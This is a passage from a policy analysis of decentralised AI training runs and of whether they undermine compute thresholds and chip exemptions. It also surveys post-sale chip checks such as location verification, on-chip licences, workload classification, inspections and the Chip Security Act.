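Average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

The update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a better model than plain averaging.

The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's inventors trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In a later version, the sites send different parts of the model at different times and keep training while the data travels.

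Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the company Covenant AI and its partners trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over the internet. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

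This is about 146 times less data. Each site kept most of what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so that information arrived late instead of being lost.

Averaging has a cost, because copies that train on different data drift apart. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to produce an equally good model:

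1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

This is a rough extrapolation, since the published runs have had far fewer sites.

Each site in DiLoCo also needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out single gaming cards for large models. Pluralis Research, a company that wants to train models on volunteers' hardware, avoided this requirement by dividing a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages. Each participant held only one stage (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

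Participants then had to pass intermediate results from stage to stage. Each small batch of text would normally have produced about 671 megabits to send between one stage and the next, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that participants could send a hundredth of this and still reconstruct the full results. Several participants held copies of each stage, and they averaged a random 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps to stop the copies from diverging.

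*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes giving each section of a model its own training goal. A machine could then train one section without waiting for the others, using only a few gigabytes of memory. Their best model performed almost as well as an ordinary one trained on the same text, but both were tiny by current standards. In simulated internet conditions, quality fell sharply when less than about 60 per cent of updates arrived in time.

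### What the published runs achieved

The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first language model with 10 billion parameters trained on machines around the world. The table compares it with three later runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. The FLOP figures for the first three runs are based on six operations per parameter per token.

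| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s in total | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | About 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in all, with up to 20 contributing at once | 67.1% on MMLU |
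| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer cards, plus the organiser's own | Training error close to that of a comparable centralised run |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method can produce a useful model. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored about as well on MMLU as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the internet links reduced the model's quality.

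Covenant's participants spent about 94.5 per cent of their time computing, compared with 82.1 per cent for INTELLECT-1. These figures do not show how fast the chips ran while they were computing. With 20 participants, each processing 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each of 30 steps, a round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. The average speed was therefore:

6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × (20 × 192 × 2,048 × 30) ÷ 1,270 ≈ 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second

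Each participant had at least eight B200s, so this throughput is less than a quarter of the chips' 16-bit peak. About 205 H100s in one cluster could do the same work at 40 per cent of their peak.

Covenant's participants were also too large to qualify for the draft treaty's exemption, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100s. INTELLECT-1 is a better test of the threshold because each of its nodes had eight H100s, half the limit. If no two nodes shared a building or a fast network, then exempt clusters completed a training run that used six times the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty requires advance approval.

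Pluralis-8B comes closest to showing what gaming cards can do together. Over 40 days, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run continued throughout. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63 per cent as much text as a centralised H100 system. But the total was small:

3.08 × 10^22 ÷ 40 days ≈ 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second

That is about what 23 H100s could do at 40 per cent of peak speed. Pluralis also supplied a good part of the hardware. It ran the first and last stages on its own machines and kept four more in each of the other stages, 44 in all. It required contributors to have a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the typical home upload speed.

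Separate devices can cooperate more easily in reinforcement learning, because most of them only have to generate answers and send them back. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a run on a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and those that generated answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which the finished model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

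0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a larger model than any of these, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 with China Mobile. Its announcement gives no FLOP figure or number of training tokens, and the parameter count alone does not show that the run was large, because a company can train a very large model briefly. 0G Labs said in March 2026 that it had begun training the model again in public.

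### How far these runs are from the frontier

None of the four runs in the table reached 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a seventh as much computing as DeepSeek's V3 and about a thousandth as much as a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thought this unlikely to happen before 2030.

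So far, the 2026 runs in the table are below that 20-fold growth trend. Epoch AI estimated the largest earlier runs at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls inside that range, and Pluralis-8B used half as much computing as INTELLECT-1. A few months is too short to establish that growth has slowed.

The number of willing participants may limit growth more than the technology does. Epoch AI considered two precedents:

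- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. That is 30 times Covenant's speed and would allow a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
- The Bitcoin network contains equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money could pay for enough AI chips to do a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's speed is not directly applicable to AI, which is a different kind of work. Bitcoin miners invested in hardware because the network pays them. Covenant also rewarded participants through a blockchain, but a training project would need to earn far more to attract billions of dollars in hardware.

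Slow connections are less of a problem for Pluralis's method when the model is larger. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within each layer, so participants spend more of their time computing. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain disappears if a larger model needs more stages, and that new participants take longer to download a larger stage.

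AI companies' choices suggest that the losses are still substantial. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that companies continue to build giant data centres even though it is hard to get enough electricity to one place. When they divide a run, they can use their own linked data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer might spread a run over a dozen such sites. Because the company would own all of them, a regulator could count the chips much more easily than in a run with hundreds of volunteers.

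In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated joining clusters that were each below the draft treaty's threshold, and found that together they could exceed existing and proposed training limits, though at rising cost. Decentralised training therefore threatens a limit well below the frontier, such as 10^24 FLOP, long before it threatens the lead of the largest companies.

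### Counting by owner, country or training run

Counting all of an owner's chips together, including rented ones, stops one company from running ten exempt clusters. Cloud companies already record who rents their chips and for how long, and Ansari rates using these records as feasible today. But each provider sees only its own customers. Someone could divide a run among several providers, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring", and the providers would have to share information to notice it.

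Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider would keep a running total of a customer's chip use and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold. This would protect privacy well because the provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code. But an agency would still have to combine the totals from different providers and add customers' use of their own chips.

An owner's total does nothing about a run with 330 separate contributors. A country could instead limit all its exempt clusters together, as the nuclear safeguards agreements do with exempt material. For the draft treaty, however, the number would have to be very low. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the number of H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year is:

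10^24 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds) ≈ 80

That is five clusters of 16 H100s for a whole country, which would practically abolish the exemption. The nuclear total works because it is an eighth of the plutonium a country might need for a bomb. With a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives 8,000 H100s, or 500 exempt clusters, which might be workable for a small or medium-sized country.

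Regulators could also apply the limit to the whole training run, regardless of who supplies the chips, and make its organiser responsible for reporting the total. All the published runs had someone who could do this. Pluralis admitted every contributor through a single service that checked the hardware and assigned it a stage. Covenant used a validator, a program that scored participants' work and chose which contributions to include. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training project was fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for it.

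This rule would suit open projects, which have to advertise for participants and often publish their progress. It would not stop an organiser who ignored it, so regulators would also need to know where the chips were.

### Memory limits and chip registers

A limit on each site's memory works differently from a limit on its speed. If every site has to hold the whole model, adding sites increases the computing power but not the size of the model. The draft treaty's cap of 1,280 GB allows about 80 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

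6 × 80 × 10^9 × (20 × 80 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is just under the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Lowering the memory cap to 320 GB would allow a model of 20 billion parameters and reduce the matching training run to about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Cutting the memory to a quarter cuts the computing to a sixteenth because a smaller model also needs less training text.

Developers can train a small model on much more text than this, though each additional token helps less. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. Developers can also divide the model among sites, as Pluralis did, but then the sites have to communicate much more. A memory limit therefore makes combining devices less productive but doesn't prevent it. It would also affect a larger number of legitimate owners, since four H100s have a total of 320 GB.

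Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory bandwidth and on the networking equipment inside servers. Low-communication methods work over slow links between sites, but the chips within a site still need fast links if they share a large model. Each Covenant participant split the model across its B200s. A buyer of gaming cards would find that harder to do, however high the cards' total TPP.

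A chip register would record who owns each chip and where it is, from the factory to disposal, much as START's records tracked missiles for mobile launchers. A regulator could use it to add up a company's clusters and notice large numbers of chips accumulating in small installations. Rahman recommends both tracking chips and setting memory and computing thresholds for clusters. Data-centre chips suit a register because they are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Finding the millions already sold would be the hardest part.

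Meters built into chips could count the operations that each chip performs, wherever it is. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. Until then, a register could show how many chips an owner had but not whether they were working together.

Registering every gaming card would be much harder, because there are so many of them and owners resell them freely. A register could start with cards that have, say, 48 GB of memory or more. This would include the RTX Pro 5500, with 84 GB, and leave out the RTX 5090 and almost every other card people buy for games. Workshops that double a card's memory would have to register the rebuilt cards, and regulators would have to find the workshops that didn't.

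## Checking that exempt hardware stays in exempt use

A regulator usually decides whether to exempt a chip at the time of sale, based on the product and the buyer. But the owner may later move a gaming card into a server, rent out a research cluster or resell the chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing requires some data centres to seek authorisation when their use changes, but somebody has to notice and report the change.

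A change of use was easier to detect under the missile treaties than it is with AI chips. To turn a training silo into an operational launcher, a country had to bring in a missile, which the other side's satellites might see. But an owner can switch a graphics card from running a game to running a language model in seconds, with no visible change.

Nvidia has twice tried to restrict its gaming cards to their intended use, with a contract in 2017 and a technical limit in 2021. Its reasons were commercial, but it faced the same problem as a regulator and had more control over the cards than any regulator does.

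### The 2017 driver licence

A computer operates a graphics card through software called a driver. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards and its Titan cards, a more expensive line popular with researchers. It added the clause "The SOFTWARE is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with one exception for blockchain processing, which includes mining cryptocurrency.

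The clause did not define a data centre. Nvidia said it wanted to discourage large commercial installations, because it had not designed gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. It did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards on a smaller scale. Nvidia also had a financial reason for the change, because it sold data-centre cards at several times the price.

There seem to be no public figures on compliance with the clause. The largest cloud companies rent out Nvidia's data-centre cards, but smaller services such as RunPod and Vast.ai openly offer RTX 4090s. Chinese AI companies ran rebuilt RTX 4090Ds in their servers. Nvidia does not appear to have sued anyone under the clause. The clause probably had the most effect on companies that depended on Nvidia for future supplies, and little effect on buyers who could get cards from a shop.

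### The mining limiter

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned coins by repeating one calculation as fast as they could, and gaming graphics cards did it well. By early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. On 18 February Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would detect the mining calculation and run it at about half speed. Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of cards that could not drive a display.

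The RTX 3060 went on sale a week later, and by mid-March some owners were mining at full speed. Nvidia responded with a revised version and, from May, added the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. Mining programs recovered about 70 per cent of full speed by August 2021 and all of it in May 2022. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and Nvidia left the limiter out of its next generation of cards.

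The limiter may have deterred some miners for about a year. But card prices stayed well above list price throughout 2021 and fell only as cryptocurrencies lost value, so there is little reason to think the limiter had much effect.

Nvidia had designed the chip, the firmware and the driver, and the limiter had to recognise only one well-known calculation. A similar limiter for AI would be harder to write, because games also use neural networks, and training shares most of its arithmetic with inference. The cut in the RTX 5090D's AI speed avoids this difficulty by applying to all AI arithmetic, so it slows lawful and unlawful work equally.

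Mining also showed that a product's label is a poor guide to its use. In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors that mining had driven much of the growth in its gaming revenue in its 2018 financial year.

### What each check could reveal

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to check or restrict chips after sale:

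| Method | What it reveals | State in 2026 | Gaming cards already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location from signal delay | The farthest a chip can be from a known server | In use on some data-centre chips | Not reliably, because the cards cannot securely prove their identity |
| Licence held on the chip | Which chips have asked to keep running | Designs only, for controlling AI use | No |
| Limits on linking chips | Nothing, but they restrict use | Simple forms in gaming cards | Only through the driver, which an owner can replace |
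| Workload classification | Whether a computer is probably training AI | Usable where the data centre cooperates | Yes in such a data centre, but hardly at home |
| Site inspection | How many chips are there and, with access to records, what they do | In use | Yes, on premises that have to admit inspectors |

### Location from signal delay

A chip could report its position by GPS, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an owner could fake the signal, which often cannot get through a data centre's walls anyway. Most proposals instead use "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

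Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a data centre in southern Malaysia has declared a chip, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 10 milliseconds:

10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km

The nearest part of China's Hainan province is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away.

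A slow reply reveals much less about where a chip is, because each extra millisecond adds 100 km to its maximum possible distance from the landmark. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes southern China, or from one next door on a congested network. Regulators would therefore need landmarks close to places such as Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. The method is hard to cheat unless someone extracts the key, because an owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light.

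The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. Building in extra hardware can cost more. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon recalls a 2020 study in which embedded location tracking would have raised the cost of a microcontroller from $2 to $5. An extra $3 would hardly matter on a $1,999 graphics card, but the added cost might be higher for a much more complex chip.

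Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's system relies on the confidential-computing functions of its latest chips, which let a chip prove its identity and protect data while processing it. Nvidia has not offered these functions on its gaming cards. A driver update could make a gaming card reply to a landmark, but the landmark would have no way to verify which card had replied. Many owners would also refuse the update or keep their computers offline.

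For most exempt cards, location does not show whether the use is exempt. A Chinese company may lawfully own an RTX 5090D in China, so finding the card there does not show how it is used. Delay measurements also could not reliably show whether a hundred cards formed one cluster, because a distance of 5 km changes the round trip by only 0.05 milliseconds, which ordinary variation on the internet would hide. They would help more with an exemption that depends on which country the chip is in or on the chip staying at a declared site, although they could miss a move across town.

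### Licences held on the chip

A chip could also require a current licence to run normally. The maker or a regulator would issue a signed licence for a certain period or number of operations, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. To renew it, the owner might have to declare where the chip was and what it was being used for.

Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks the licence and can block essential circuits. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up no more than 0.5 per cent of them.
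- A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which would inspect everything entering and leaving the AI chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- The performance counters that H100s already contain. This would be the cheapest design and the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and the chip's firmware can reach them.

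Some commercial software already uses temporary licences. Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides one card among several virtual desktops, obtains a licence from a server and reduces performance if it cannot get one. But no AI chip on sale appears to have a tamper-resistant licence that limits its use. Nobody can add new circuits to the gaming cards already in people's computers, and owners could avoid a licence check in a new driver by keeping the old driver.

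A licence for a set number of operations also cannot ensure that they are used for inference rather than training. At 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 10^21 operations in 30 days. If a licence allows that much for inference, a thousand licensed chips can do 10^24 operations in a month, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit on training. The licensing authority would still have to add up each owner's chips and find out how they were connected.

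Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, supports licences of this kind. In 2025 he proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting.

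### Limits on linking chips

Gaming cards already have a simple limit on linking. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, had a connector for a fast direct link to a second card, but Nvidia left it off the RTX 4090. This limit is durable because an owner cannot add the connector by changing software.

Software limits are weaker. Nvidia's driver also prevented RTX 4090s from reading one another's memory directly. In April 2024, outside programmers published a modified driver that restored this ability. It removed some of the delay in transfers between cards but did not make their slot connections any faster.

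BIS and RAND have described fixed sets, which lock chips into groups. These would be stronger, but no company appears to sell one. The maker would need a new design, and the lock would inconvenience researchers who want to connect a few cards. A regulator would learn nothing from the set and would have to trust the lock or test samples. Nobody could add such a lock to the gaming cards already sold, which exchange data through other companies' motherboards and network cards.

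### Power and network measurements

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a computer is doing from external signs such as its power use and network traffic. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on records from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supercomputer identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used power and network traffic measurements from the whole cluster, and measurements of chip core and memory activity from individual machines.

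No one has systematically tested these classifiers against owners who try to disguise their work. The classifiers are also less accurate when someone spreads a training run over several providers, as they would to combine small exempt clusters.

Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 exempt clusters are secretly training a large model, and a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of cluster:

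Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Only about one alarm in six would be correct. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a seizure or a public accusation.

Power use alone is a less precise guide to what a data centre is doing. Ansari cites the training of BLOOM, an open language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A utility can detect a load of that size, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But other heavy computing can look the same, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

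Workload classification costs little where a data centre already records these measurements for billing and maintenance. Because it uses existing records, it is also one of the few checks that would work on gaming cards already sold, if the cards are in a data centre whose operator cooperates. In a home there is little to detect, because an RTX 5090 draws at most 575 watts, less than most hair dryers. Even 38 of them, enough to cross the draft treaty's threshold, would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

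Monitoring the requests that customers send to an AI service can't replace checks on exempt hardware. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing inference and found that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But the ratings cover models run by those providers, and Ansari treats models on people's own computers as a gap in coverage.

### Site inspection

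Inspectors can count chips, read their serial numbers and see how they are connected. They can establish what the chips have been used for only if the owner provides job records or lets them run tests. An owner who knows a visit is coming can stop a forbidden job and start a permitted one, but hiding a few hundred servers is much harder.

Visits take staff time, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers video inspections a cheaper alternative but warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the video. It suggests checking signal delay first and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. Signal delay cannot be used to track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are switched off.

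A seller can inspect hardware only if the customer allows it. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had put its Singapore-based customer Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate, according to Infobae.

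Threatening to refuse future sales puts strong pressure on a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but not on someone who bought gaming cards from a distributor. Inspectors could examine those cards in a company's server room if the law gave them access. Inspecting private homes for a few cards would be very intrusive and would find almost nothing of interest. START could do without inspections of space-launch sites because it capped the number of boosters and tracked them in its records, but exempt gaming cards are neither capped nor tracked.

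### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

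Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with few changes, to the annual defence act. Both chambers still had to pass the act, as they have in each of the last fifty years.

The version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dates from June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a restricted destination. The text would accept:

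- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips;
- location checks through landmark servers.

The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and user. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

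The Act does not require these mechanisms on products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", which is nearly the same test as in the export exemption for gaming cards. The RTX Pro 5500s that Chinese internet companies have ordered would probably need no location check, because Nvidia sells them as workstation cards. The Act would help find smuggled H100s, but it would not make the use of exempt cards any easier to check.

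One provision calls for the Commerce Department to recommend ways of loosening export rules for chips that carry security mechanisms. This could eventually lead to a different kind of exemption, based on checks that continue after the sale instead of on the maker's marketing.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

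Nvidia already had much of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

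Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The announcement also covers only data-centre chips. It weakens the claim that tracking those chips is infeasible, but provides no evidence that Nvidia could track gaming cards.

### Privacy and security in consumer devices

Some object on security grounds that any control built into a chip gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could compromise the systems the chips run. Critics quoted by AI Frontiers compare these checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware whose keys officials could obtain. Chinese regulators have questioned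 Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies building.

Supporters reply that a location check does not need access to the owner's data. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that existing methods can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its user does. This is a good answer for checks that measure signal delay, where the chip only has to sign a short message. A faulty check could still expose a computer to attack, as could a fault in any other driver software.

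The reply is much weaker for licences that can switch a chip off. Anyone who stole the signing key might be able to issue false licences, and a failure at the licensing authority could disable many computers at once. Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it does not involve such controls. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, which is not a prohibition, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

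Workload checks raise the most serious privacy concern because they reveal what people do with their computers. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade association ITI objected to a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods". The phrase also appears in the marked-up text of the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga's 2026 text omits the phrase but requires the department to study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

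Even a location check on a gaming card would record when a household's computer was on and roughly where it was. Signal delay alone cannot identify a street, but the computer's internet address and the card's serial number might help identify the owner. Game companies already collect similar information through online accounts and anti-cheating software, but players choose those services and can leave them. A compulsory check would send this information to a government, often a foreign one.

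Those burdens are hard to justify for millions of people who own one card each, but easier to justify for a company with thousands of workstation cards in a server room, which already keeps an inventory and has less claim to privacy than a household. A regulator could require the company to declare its cards and accept audits. This requires no changes to the chips, so it would work on cards already sold if the regulator had legal authority over the company. The United States has little such authority over a buyer inside China, so it would have to set conditions before the cards were exported or rely on Chinese authorities to check.
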